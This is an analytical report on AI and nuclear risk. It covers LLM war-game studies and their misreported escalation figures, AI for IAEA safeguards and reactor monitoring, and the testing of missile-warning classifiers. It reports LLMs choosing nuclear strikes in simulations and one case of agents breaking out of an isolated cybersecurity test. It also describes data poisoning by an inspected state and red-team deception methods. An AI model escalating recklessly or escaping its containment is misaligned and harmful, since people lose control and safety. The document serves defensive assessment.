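GPT-5.2 never chose full-scale nuclear war, contrary to some of the paper's footnotes. According to the main text, it chose a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. In Payne's list of peaks for each scenario, replacing these two accidents with GPT-5.2's actual choices lowers the median from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike.

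The models' accuracy in predicting their opponents' actions is relevant to an adviser that has to assess an adversary's intentions. Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual action on the escalation scale 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. This is a generous standard, because all the conventional options fall between 3 and 100. A model that predicted military exercises (40) would count as right even if the opponent launched a full-scale assault (80).

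Some of the worst mistakes came from relying on an opponent's past behaviour. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. In both games, on that same turn, an accident raised GPT-5.2's action to full-scale war. The models also handled accidents badly. These occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts suggested that models consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none did. In Payne's examples, opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. An LLM adviser that did the same after a stray missile or a false alarm would give a leader a persuasive reason to respond to an attack that nobody had intended.

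### What the 95% figure measures

Many news reports said that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* described at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. The headline of King's College London's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, which is much milder. Both figures come from Payne's paper, and the King's release also includes the figure for tactical use in a quote from Payne.

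| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 100% of games | At least one side reached nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration |
| 95% of games | Both sides reached nuclear signalling |
| 95% of games | At least one side took an action at 450 or above |
| 76% of games | At least one side took an action at 850 or above |
| 64% to 86% of a model's games | That model itself took an action at 450 or above |

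The two 95% figures can both be right, since each is 20 games out of 21. The figures for individual models are lower because a game counts towards the 95% even if only one side crosses the threshold. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls Payne's work more carefully caveated than most headlines, but it confuses the categories. It gives 95% for games in which at least one side signalled, when the correct figure is 100%.

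The "tactical use" label is also too broad. It covers every action from 450 upwards, including the two options at 850 and 950, described as threats and preparations. A side that threatened cities without firing a weapon would count as having used one. Payne mentions three such threats that seem to have come before any nuclear strike. If they occurred in separate games with no later strike, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would have involved real nuclear use. Accidents probably inflate the tactical-use figure too, because the results for full-scale war count them.

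The share of games with nuclear use is also a poor measure of how often the models chose nuclear weapons. According to an appendix, 28 of their decisions before the last turn of a game were for actions at 450 or above. Even if both sides had also chosen such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 decisions, so the true share is between about 4% and 11%. An average game had about 31 decisions, so if each had an independent 5% chance of nuclear use, about 80% of games would include it.

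This doesn't make the result harmless, since even one nuclear strike is a catastrophe. But it does mean that Payne's 95% of games and the 2% of answers in Jensen and colleagues' test are not directly comparable.

The three full-scale wars are too few to estimate any rate. An online critique illustrates this with its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Two of the wars were accidents and one was a deliberate choice, so the title is accurate for these three, but it would be absurd as a general conclusion.

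### How much the games can show

The models were playing assigned characters. One of the two leaders was an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk, "prone to dramatic gestures", so some of the bravado came from the role. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the roles could still have made all of them more aggressive.

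The rules of the game are a more serious problem. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities had limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side that made a concession usually lost territory and got no credit under the rules for benefits such as lives saved or a settlement, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. In the scenario where Gemini chose full-scale war, it had been told in the briefing that success required "decisive nuclear action". Its choice shows that a model may act on an alarming briefing, but it doesn't show a general preference for nuclear war.

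Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a human comparison group. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but no historical crisis had the game's rules, and human players who wanted to win might also have used nuclear weapons.

The deadline result is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large in that direction about three times in 1,000. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the imminent first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. The mix of opponents differed too, with five of the eight games with a deadline played against Gemini, while two of the six without one were the two sides of a single game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne acknowledges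 that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of scenarios, though he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadlines. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. Touchent and Jensen et al. tested some later versions, but neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing their results can show how much a study's set-up affects the model's behaviour.

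| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a named state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis and try to win | An action at 450 or above in 64% of games, but full-scale war never chosen |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear-armed side in a board game | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

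The measures differ, so the table can't give a single escalation rate for GPT-5.2, and there may not be one. A model's behavior in one test shows very little about how it would behave with another prompt, whether a developer is reporting that it was cautious or a critic that it was reckless.

### What follows for advice and for launch authority

These tests don't estimate the risk that an AI system would start a nuclear war. None of the models had access to weapons, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. The results are another reason to keep that promise, but the case for human control doesn't depend on them.

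The results matter more for advice, which those promises may not cover. None of the tests included a leader who read the advice and then decided, so they don't measure how often people would follow it. They do show that the advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis. Deadlines are a concern because a President may have only seven or eight minutes to choose. A prompt written in a real crisis would probably mention that time was short, although Payne's deadlines were a fixed number of turns and a model doesn't experience time pressure as a person does.

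Asking the model the same question several times and showing the leader the spread of answers would reveal some of the instability, but not the errors that the model makes every time. Using several models might help if they don't make the same mistakes. Reading the model's reasoning is a weak check because the text may not reflect what produced the answer.

A language model advising on a crisis can influence the decision by leaving out an option. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original options didn't allow. A list of crisis options should therefore always include waiting for more evidence and contacting the adversary, whether or not the model proposes them.

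Saltini's proposed moratorium would keep LLMs out of crisis advice entirely, and nothing in these tests justifies an exception. LLMs are better used in peacetime planning, where planners can run a scenario hundreds of times, change the wording, compare the results with what human experts recommend, and discard most of the output. In that setting, an unexpected nuclear threat in one run out of five would give planners something useful to discuss.

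## Applying the checks to inspections and nuclear plants

Peacetime planners can discard a bad suggestion because they have time to examine it. Safeguards inspectors and plant engineers usually have time too, and they have far more data than a missile warning centre. A false alarm may take an inspector a few seconds to review or cause a power company to shut down a plant unnecessarily. The same checks therefore allow much more use of AI in civil nuclear work, although a missed diversion of nuclear material and bad advice to reactor operators remain serious problems.

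### AI on surveillance-camera footage

Cameras let inspectors confirm that nobody has secretly moved nuclear material or misused a facility. In 2021, the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 of them, which ran day and night. Inspectors have usually used motion detection, which marks frames where something has changed, but in a busy hall it marks every worker who walks past.

Researchers at the IAEA and two US national laboratories tried deep learning instead. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a model they trained to find the casks that carry spent fuel, which contains plutonium. The model scored a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 surveillance images. This measure combines how many casks the model found with how many of its detections were right, so it isn't the percentage of casks found.

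Three years later, an IAEA team described a system that tracks spent fuel casks from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU plants, which use a Canadian reactor design. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's detection accuracy in tests was "far superior" to that of motion detection. Servers analyse the footage automatically, and the review software flags events and prepares a report template for an inspector to complete.

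The test result is encouraging, but it covers only casks. Someone diverting fuel might use a type of container that wasn't in the model's training data. The old motion-detection software would still register that something moved, so it would be sensible to keep it running even if the new model is better at recognising routine transfers.

Experts at a January 2025 workshop, summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, agreed that AI already helps to review footage but can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A false positive does little harm only if it goes no further than the inspector reviewing it. If it became an official finding, a government could be falsely accused of hiding nuclear material.

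### Ten frames in a million

Suppose the cameras at one plant record 1,000,000 frames, and ten of them show undeclared activity. A model flags 95% of such frames and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag nine or ten of the ten frames and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged frame in 1,050 shows undeclared activity.

Alarms that are right this rarely can still be useful in inspections, because an inspector only has to look at the picture, whereas a missile warning this unreliable could never justify a launch. The table compares this setting with a more sensitive one, assuming an inspector spends five seconds on each frame.

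| Model setting | Frames flagged | Undeclared frames found, on average | Time to review the flagged frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% detection, 1% false positives | About 10,000 | 9.5 | 14 hours |
| 99% detection, 5% false positives | About 50,000 | 9.9 | 69 hours |

Viewing every frame would take about 1,390 hours, so either setting saves a great deal of work. The more sensitive one takes another 56 hours and finds 0.4 more frames on average. The extra time is probably worthwhile if a missed frame could hide the removal of spent fuel, but a warning centre couldn't accept five times as many false alarms so easily.

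The missed frame matters most because nobody is likely to look at it. People examine the flagged frames and correct the false positives within seconds, but they don't watch the other 990,000. Spot checks don't help much, because an inspector who viewed 10,000 of the unflagged frames at random would have only a 1% chance of seeing any particular missed frame.

The detection rate per frame can also mislead. If the ten frames show ten separate events, there is a 40% chance that the model misses at least one at the first setting, assuming its errors are independent. If they all show one event, the model needs to detect the cask in only one frame, and it would almost never miss all ten if its errors were independent. But those frames share the same lighting, camera angle and object, so whatever hides a cask in one probably hides it in the others. In the worst case, the model misses the whole event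 5% of the time. An assessor should therefore test the model on whole events and measure the share it misses, rather than test it on shuffled frames.

Inspectors also have seals, radiation measurements and the plant's accounts of its material, any of which might reveal what the camera software missed. IAEA's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* covers AI for both surveillance and spent fuel verification, and calls for combining data science with physics. This is good advice as long as the data science and physics checks stay independent. If developers trained both models on one operator's records, a false record could cause errors in both.

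### When the inspected party controls the scene

An inspected state already controls the building that the cameras monitor, whereas anyone trying to deceive a missile warning system has to reach its sensors or data from outside. The state knows where the cameras are and decides when work takes place, how bright the hall is and what moves through it.

The state may also supply the training data, because the footage comes from its own plants and its declarations help inspectors label what they see. A government planning a diversion years ahead could make activity that looks like the diversion part of the plant's routine, so that the model learns to treat it as normal. Like a staged missile test, this would have the effect of data poisoning without anyone altering a file.

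*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for rigorous records of where all third-party data and models come from. Such records would expose tampering but not a routine staged by the inspected state. Training on footage from several countries and testing on scenes that state has never seen would give better protection. The IAEA should also label the data itself where it can.

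Inspectors' questions could also reveal the model's weaknesses. If they ask about a particular afternoon, the state learns that something attracted attention, and it can infer that activity they never ask about may have gone unnoticed. Inspectors could make this harder to exploit by also asking about some randomly chosen footage that the model didn't flag. No case of a state manipulating a safeguards model in these ways is publicly known, but an assessor has to consider the possibility because the state has both the strongest motive and the best access.

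### Satellite images and arms control

A model could compare new satellite images of a nuclear site with old ones and flag fresh construction or unusual vehicles. There is little public evidence of how well this works for safeguards. Participants in the IAEA workshop recommended developing internal benchmarks for satellite imagery to test models under safeguards conditions. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because models can learn from huge numbers of images of cars and ships, but there are few uranium enrichment plants to learn from. Participants also suggested trying synthetic training data and checking whether it helps in real conditions.

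AI for arms-control verification is still mostly a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a roundtable that February, lists verification support among the lower-risk uses to prioritise, but warns against letting such tools spread gradually into more sensitive decisions. Using software to count launchers seems reasonable when analysts have weeks to check the total. If the same count went straight into a crisis briefing, that use would need a new assessment.

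Confirming that a container holds a nuclear warhead would be much harder. States don't let foreign inspectors see warhead designs, so a classifier might have to analyse radiation readings in secret and display only "warhead" or "not a warhead". Its developers would need readings from real warheads, which only the owner could provide. If the owner supplied a fake as the reference, the classifier could accept identical fakes later. Secrecy rules would stop the inspectors from examining the raw data, which is the check that depends least on the model.

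### Detecting faults and advising reactor operators

Plant software can learn how thousands of readings normally vary together. For example, it might use a reactor's power and the temperature of its cooling water to predict that a pump bearing should be at 62°C. If the sensor reads 68°C and the prediction is usually within two degrees, the software reports an anomaly. An engineer can then compare the reading with another instrument's or inspect the pump.

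The nuclear industry has researched such methods for decades, as IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* explains. But ONR reported in April 2026 that there were only limited examples in operation, particularly in safety-related roles.

Rare events remain a problem even when data is abundant. If software checks 2,000 sensors once a minute, it makes about a billion checks a year, and a false positive rate of one in a million produces roughly three false alarms a day. A maintenance engineer can cope with that, but a control-room operator already handling a fault might not. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a research report for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, warns that frequent false positives can strain operators and other plant systems even when the software has no safety role.

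Some kinds of plant data are also scarce. Operators have years of readings from normal running and common faults, but very few from serious accidents. Developers can also have few manufacturing defects to learn from when manufacturing is good, as in ONR's example of software that examines radiographs of components. In that example, a false positive means unnecessary rework, and a false negative leaves a defect in place.

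Other software could advise operators by ranking alarms or answering questions about procedures. Adelard generally places advisory software in its low-risk group because a person still has to act. But it recognises that such software could mislead operators about critical tasks, and that some errors are too plausible for a person to notice. An assessor therefore needs to know which decisions the advice covers and what operators can check it against.

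### Falsified readings and separate safety systems

False sensor data can hide a real fault or simulate one. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Ralph Langner, who analysed its code, found that one version replayed recordings of normal readings while it interfered with the machines. An anomaly detector that received those recordings would have detected nothing unusual.

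Anomaly detection can still expose cruder falsification, because a single altered reading will no longer fit the others. It is much weaker against a consistent set of false readings. If engineers keep retraining the model on recent data, it may also come to classify gradual changes as normal. Operators can check the readings against an instrument with its own wiring and display, which doesn't rely on the same data.

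Misleading information can cause an accident without any attacker. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings convinced them that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

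A reactor's protection system shuts it down when readings cross fixed limits. Plants keep this system separate from advisory software so that a software fault can't prevent a shutdown. The software can receive a copy of the plant's data without being able to send commands back. Adelard argues that developers who claim their AI has no effect on safety functions must demonstrate that it can't interfere with them. This is not quite enough, because people can still override the protection system. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system worked, but operators overrode it because they misunderstood the plant's condition. Bad advice from an AI system could have the same effect, however well engineers had separated it from the protection system.

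AI could also serve as an additional trigger for shutting down a reactor. In Adelard's example, a conventional system or an operator provides backup, so an AI error should not prevent a necessary shutdown. False positives would cause outages, and at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose $1.2 million in sales for each day offline. Unnecessary shutdowns also place demands on safety equipment, so they carry some risk.

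### What civil nuclear regulators have published

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) divide uses of AI by the effect of a failure and by how much the system does without human involvement in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024).

| Effect of a failure | People can check the output before acting on it | People have little or no time to check |
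| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or none on safety or security | More freedom to deploy AI | Maintain the model and control changes to it |
| Possibly significant | Verify every output thoroughly, for example in the design of safety systems | The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm, for example in reactor control |

The regulators warn that a use of AI can look safer than it is. In their example, AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which leads to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns. These cause the reactor to shut down too, so the protection system has to work more than it should. An assessor who considered only the turbine would miss the increased risk.

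Most importantly, they state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also think that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. They therefore rely on the surrounding design for safety, such as simple conventional equipment that limits the AI's outputs and layers of protection that fail independently. They write that in some cases the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

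This advice has no legal force, and the paper is explicitly neither a set of requirements nor guidance. One regulator's approval of a system doesn't bind the other two. The regulators thought nuclear standards written for AI were unlikely to arrive soon, and suggested starting from existing standards for software and control systems.

Publications since then have mostly developed the same approach:

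- In September 2025 the IAEA published its report on AI in nuclear power. It offers information and expert opinion, not a consensus of member states.
- ONR's April 2026 report found no fundamental reason why two proposed image-analysis systems would be incompatible with British regulation. But it is not a formal regulatory position, and it cites research that found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.
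- OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers examined a hypothetical anomaly detector. They concluded that explanations alone are not enough where safety is at stake. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that they suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, and preventing the software from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

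The American regulator, the NRC, has so far relied largely on existing rules. In an October 2024 report, it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors among the gaps, as well as the possible use of language models for radiation safety work that the guides appear to reserve for certified professionals. The NRC is also working with French and German bodies on software that analyses text, such as reports of past events at plants. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website under an executive order of 29 September 2026, so searches for its current material may need the new term.

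### Which civil practices could carry over to nuclear warning

The practices that carry over most easily limit the damage from an error without requiring anyone to know the error rate. A warning centre could keep a simple, separate path from sensor to officer, restrict what the AI can send to other systems, and reassess the AI after every significant change. ONR's sandboxing report also found that moving software to a new use means reassessing the case for relying on it, although general lessons can carry over. A warning centre that did the same would reassess a classifier approved for tracking test flights before letting it contribute to an attack warning.

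Classifying uses by the time available for checking would help too. Launch detection belongs in the most demanding part of the regulators' table because officers must make their first report within about three minutes.

Practices that rely on operating experience are harder to transfer to missile warning. ONR suggests starting with strict controls, measuring false positives and false negatives during trials or early operation, and relaxing the controls that prove unnecessary. Suppose a plant has 200 confirmed faults in a year and its software detected 190 of them. Engineers can estimate with 95% confidence that the detection rate is between about 91% and 97%, if next year's faults are similar. A missile warning system could run for 40 years without encountering a real attack, so engineers could not estimate its detection rate in the same way.

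It would, however, provide many false alarms. A command could use that record to improve its filters or to decide how many officers to call at the lowest level of alert. But the record wouldn't justify removing a safeguard against missed attacks, because years without an attack provide no evidence about whether the system would miss one.

Reactor designers also have an advantage that more data would not give a warning centre. They can usually design the plant to shut itself down in uncertain situations. Shutting down is expensive but much safer than continuing, as long as cooling works. Nuclear warning has no response that is safe in every case. Launching on a false alarm would start a war, but a state that waited during a real attack could lose the forces it needs to retaliate.

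## What testing can show before a system is used

A missile warning centre cannot be safely shut down the way a reactor can, so it is especially important to find faults in warning software before it enters service. Testing can find many of these faults and establish an upper bound on some error rates. But the bound applies only to events like those tested, and it is often far too high for nuclear warning.

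### A test sequence with stopping points

The table sets out six stages of testing for a launch classifier that will work alongside existing equipment. The cheaper tests come first, and any stage can end the project. "Stop" means the software goes back to its developers. After a repair, testers start again at stage 2 with data the developers have never seen.

| Stage | Pass | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
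| 1. Written requirements | Each requirement has a test that the software could fail | Nobody can say which errors would be unacceptable |
| 2. Held-back data | Error rates meet the requirements with 95% confidence | Developers have seen the data, or simpler software does as well |
| 3. Simulated attacks and odd natural events | The software detects the attacks and marks strange events as unfamiliar | It confidently dismisses an attack |
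| 4. Red-teaming | Another sensor or the crew catches every deception that fools the software | One deception gets past all of them |
| 5. Operator trials | Crews accept fewer false alarms than with the old equipment and report at least as many attacks | Crews do worse on either count |
| 6. Parallel running | Engineers can explain every disagreement with the old system | The software misses a launch that the old system detected |

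A requirement that software "reliably detect launches" is too vague to test. A testable version might require an alert within 40 seconds for at least 99% of ballistic missile launches in the satellite's view, and allow false alarms for no more than one in 10,000 harmless events. It would also forbid the software from cancelling another system's alarm. The command should set these figures before anyone sees the test results, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the software achieved.

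The first stage is also the time to ask whether AI is needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, recommends first checking whether new doctrine, reorganisation or a simpler upgrade would bring similar benefits with less risk. NORAD's fixes after the false alarms of 1980, for example, included a new message format and error checks.

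For the second stage, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, describes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, adjust its settings with another, and share a third with the testers to check the finished model. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It can't contain any example from the other three and must include events unlike those in training.

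How testers divide the data matters as much as who holds it. A developer with recordings of 60 launches could cut them into 6,000 images and hold back 1,000 at random for testing. Images of nearly every launch would then appear in both the training and the test data, so the model could score well by recognising launches it had already seen. Holding back whole launches avoids this but leaves far fewer independent trials.

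### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose software fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need enough trials that software with a failure rate of p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The last column of the next table shows how long the trials would take with real test flights. It assumes 105 flights a year, the average number of Soviet tests that the American radar network had to detect in 1966 and 1967.

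| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with real test flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 29 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 286 years |

A developer who reports 300 trials without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Software that misses one launch in 150 would have a 13% chance of passing all 300 trials.

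A test that allows no failures will also reject some good software. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than a requirement of 1 in 10,000, the software still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. Testers can allow one failure if they run about 47,000 trials instead, which raises this software's chance of passing from 74% to 92%. They have to choose the rule in advance, because otherwise they could extend the test after each failure until the result looked acceptable.

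Repeated attempts at a test also weaken the evidence from passing it. Software that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 test trials without a failure. If developers submit ten versions with that failure rate, each with its own fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An assessor should ask how many versions failed before one passed.

### Why simulated trials prove less

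A simulator could run 30,000 attacks in a few days, but these would usually provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. Developers typically write a limited number of scenarios and then vary the weather, the timing or the sensor noise. If the software fails on one version of a scenario, it will probably fail on other versions too.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with a formula that gives the effective number of trials:

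Effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of variations on each scenario, and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. The table applies the formula to 300 scenarios with 100 variations each. The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures.

| Agreement within a scenario (r) | Effective trials | Failure rate that a clean test rules out |
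| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | About 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

When a test produces no failures to compare, testers can't determine r. They can get some idea of it by checking whether the software's confidence scores rise and fall together across variations.

Simulated trials may also be unrepresentative. Suppose one real event in 1,000 is of a type missing from the simulator, and the software fails on all of them. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit that 30,000 trials without a failure appeared to establish. Running more trials in the same simulator would make the result look more precise without correcting it.

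More varied tests help. In combinatorial testing, one of the methods the Pentagon's manual mentions, testers look for failures caused by combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each have more than a million possible combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. These trials might reveal that the software fails only when cloud glare coincides with a damaged sensor, but they can't reveal a failure caused by a condition nobody listed.

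The third stage should include the causes of past false alarms, such as the moonrise, the sunlit clouds, the faulty chip and the leaked test scenario, but developers know about these and will probably have prepared for them. A separate team should add its own events and, if possible, build a second simulator without seeing the first.

The manual also calls for testers to measure how closely test data resembles real operating conditions. They can do this for fires and space launches but not for a nuclear attack.

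### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, a team attacks a system as an adversary would. It should begin with the written threat model and cover each type of deception in it, from decoys to false documents. A useful exercise has several steps:

1. The command appoints people who did not build the software and will not benefit if it passes.
2. The team attacks first with the knowledge an outsider might have, then with full access to the model.
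3. It attacks the whole path from sensor to officer, because a deception that fools the classifier may still fail against the radar or the crew.
4. It records every attempt, including the failures, and how long the crew took to notice.
5. After the developers make repairs, a different team tries new deceptions, since the developers may have fixed only the old ones.

Suppose a team makes 200 attempts to deceive the system. Forty deceive the classifier, six of those also deceive the radar software, and one of those six gets past the crew as well. That one success is enough to stop the project. But a real attack's chance of success isn't necessarily 1 in 200, because an adversary who found the successful method would use it every time.

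For the same reason, the 3 ÷ p rule doesn't apply to red-teaming. The attempts aren't random samples, and 300 failed attacks may only show that the team lacked skill or time. One way to judge the team is to plant weaknesses in a copy of the system. A report of no other weaknesses is stronger evidence from a team that found 18 of 20 planted ones than from a team that found five, although both teams may miss a kind of weakness that nobody thought to plant.

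The manual requires realistic tests of AI systems to include data poisoning, attempts to deceive the model, and attempts to extract information from it. These tests need a secure site, and testers have to check that it is isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August.

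### Operator trials and parallel running

Operator trials test the crew and the software together. Each crew should work with both the old and the new equipment, in random order, and some trials should take place in the last hours of a night shift. Testers can add time pressure and interruptions. They can also suddenly shut off the AI, since crews have to be able to continue without it.

Repeated trials with the same crew are not independent, just as variations on one scenario are not. If 40 crews each handle ten false alarms and results from the same crew have a correlation (r) of 0.2, the 400 trials provide only about as much information as 143 independent ones. If no crew accepted a false alarm, the test would rule out an acceptance rate above about 2% with 95% confidence, compared with 0.75% for 400 independent trials.

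In parallel running, the new software receives live sensor data alongside the old system, but its output goes only to a separate log. Engineers investigate every event for which the two systems' outputs differ. Ideally, they first judge what happened from the raw data, without knowing which system produced which output. The trial should last at least a year, and preferably several years, to cover every season.

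This stage gives the best evidence about false alarms because the events are real. If a classifier raises ten false alarms in a year with 100,000 harmless events, testers can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 1.7 in 10,000. This assumes the events are independent, so a week of strange weather would weaken the result.

Parallel running provides much less evidence about missed launches, because there are far fewer missile tests and no nuclear attacks. It is also too slow to show that two sensors fail independently. At ten false alarms a year, engineers would need about 300 years to establish that fewer than one in 1,000 comes from a shared error.

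Errors that the old and new systems share are easy to miss because they produce no disagreement to investigate, so engineers should also check a random sample of events on which both systems gave the same answer.

The separation has to hold in a crisis, when a worried commander might ask for the new software's output. That output would then influence a nuclear decision before the software had passed its tests. To prevent this, the data link should be physically one-way, and duty officers should have no access to the log.

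During a long trial, crews continue to use older equipment that may be worse. That risk could justify a shorter trial for an urgent repair to a known fault, but probably not for a new classifier whose main benefit is speed.

### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Suppose a simple program calculates an alert score as 3a − 2b, where a and b are sensor readings, and raises an alarm above 0.5. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This proves, without testing each pair of readings, that the program will raise an alarm for every pair in those ranges.

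The same method works on small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often millions of parameters, which makes exact proofs much harder. Faster methods calculate approximate limits on a network's output, but these can be too wide to prove anything useful.

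Stating what to prove is harder. Engineers can define "no pixel changes by more than 1%" mathematically and prove that the classifier's answer stays the same under that condition, but they can't write an equation for "this heat source is a missile". That is why they trained a classifier. A model that misclassifies sunlit clouds as a missile could be provably stable against small changes and still give the same wrong answer every time.

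Formal verification is more useful for the simple software around the model than for the model itself. Engineers could prove, for example, that the AI can never cancel an alarm from the old system, or that a failure of the AI can't block the raw data. Such a proof assumes that the hardware works and that engineers described the system correctly, but it doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes.

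Testing can prove much less about language models that give advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions. It contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads.

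### Existing American certification and test rules

The US Air Force already certifies nuclear systems before they enter service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Certifying the Nuclear Fleet in a Cyber World* describes certification as the final step before a nuclear weapon system can reach initial operational capability. Certification covers procedures, equipment, facilities and staff as well as software, according to the Department of the Air Force (2024).

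The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) contains the detailed software rules. For the most critical software, an organisation independent of the developer in management, money and technical work must look for sabotage as well as mistakes. The developer can't hire the organisation's former staff to work on the software for at least three years, and the testers can't reveal their methods to the developer. At the end, the testers rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the delivered version bit by bit.

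These rules are strict but mainly meant to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. They apply to software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon, and they don't mention early warning sensors. They also exempt aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that an operator enters the target data and so supplies the human intent. By that reasoning, the rules would not cover a presidential order based on a false warning, and neither does the "always/never" requirement. Air Force safety officials decide which requirements apply, so they may be able to extend the rules to warning systems, which classified rules may already cover.

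A trained classifier would have trouble meeting some of these requirements. The source code must be intelligible and easy to audit, and developers must trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code. Testers could read the program that runs a neural network, but they couldn't trace its rejection of moonrises to a particular unit of code, because that behaviour is spread across the parameters. The ban on software that changes its own instructions would probably exclude a model that keeps learning in service, though not one with fixed parameters. A programme that can't comply may ask for a deviation, so an assessor should request the full list of deviations as well as the certificate.

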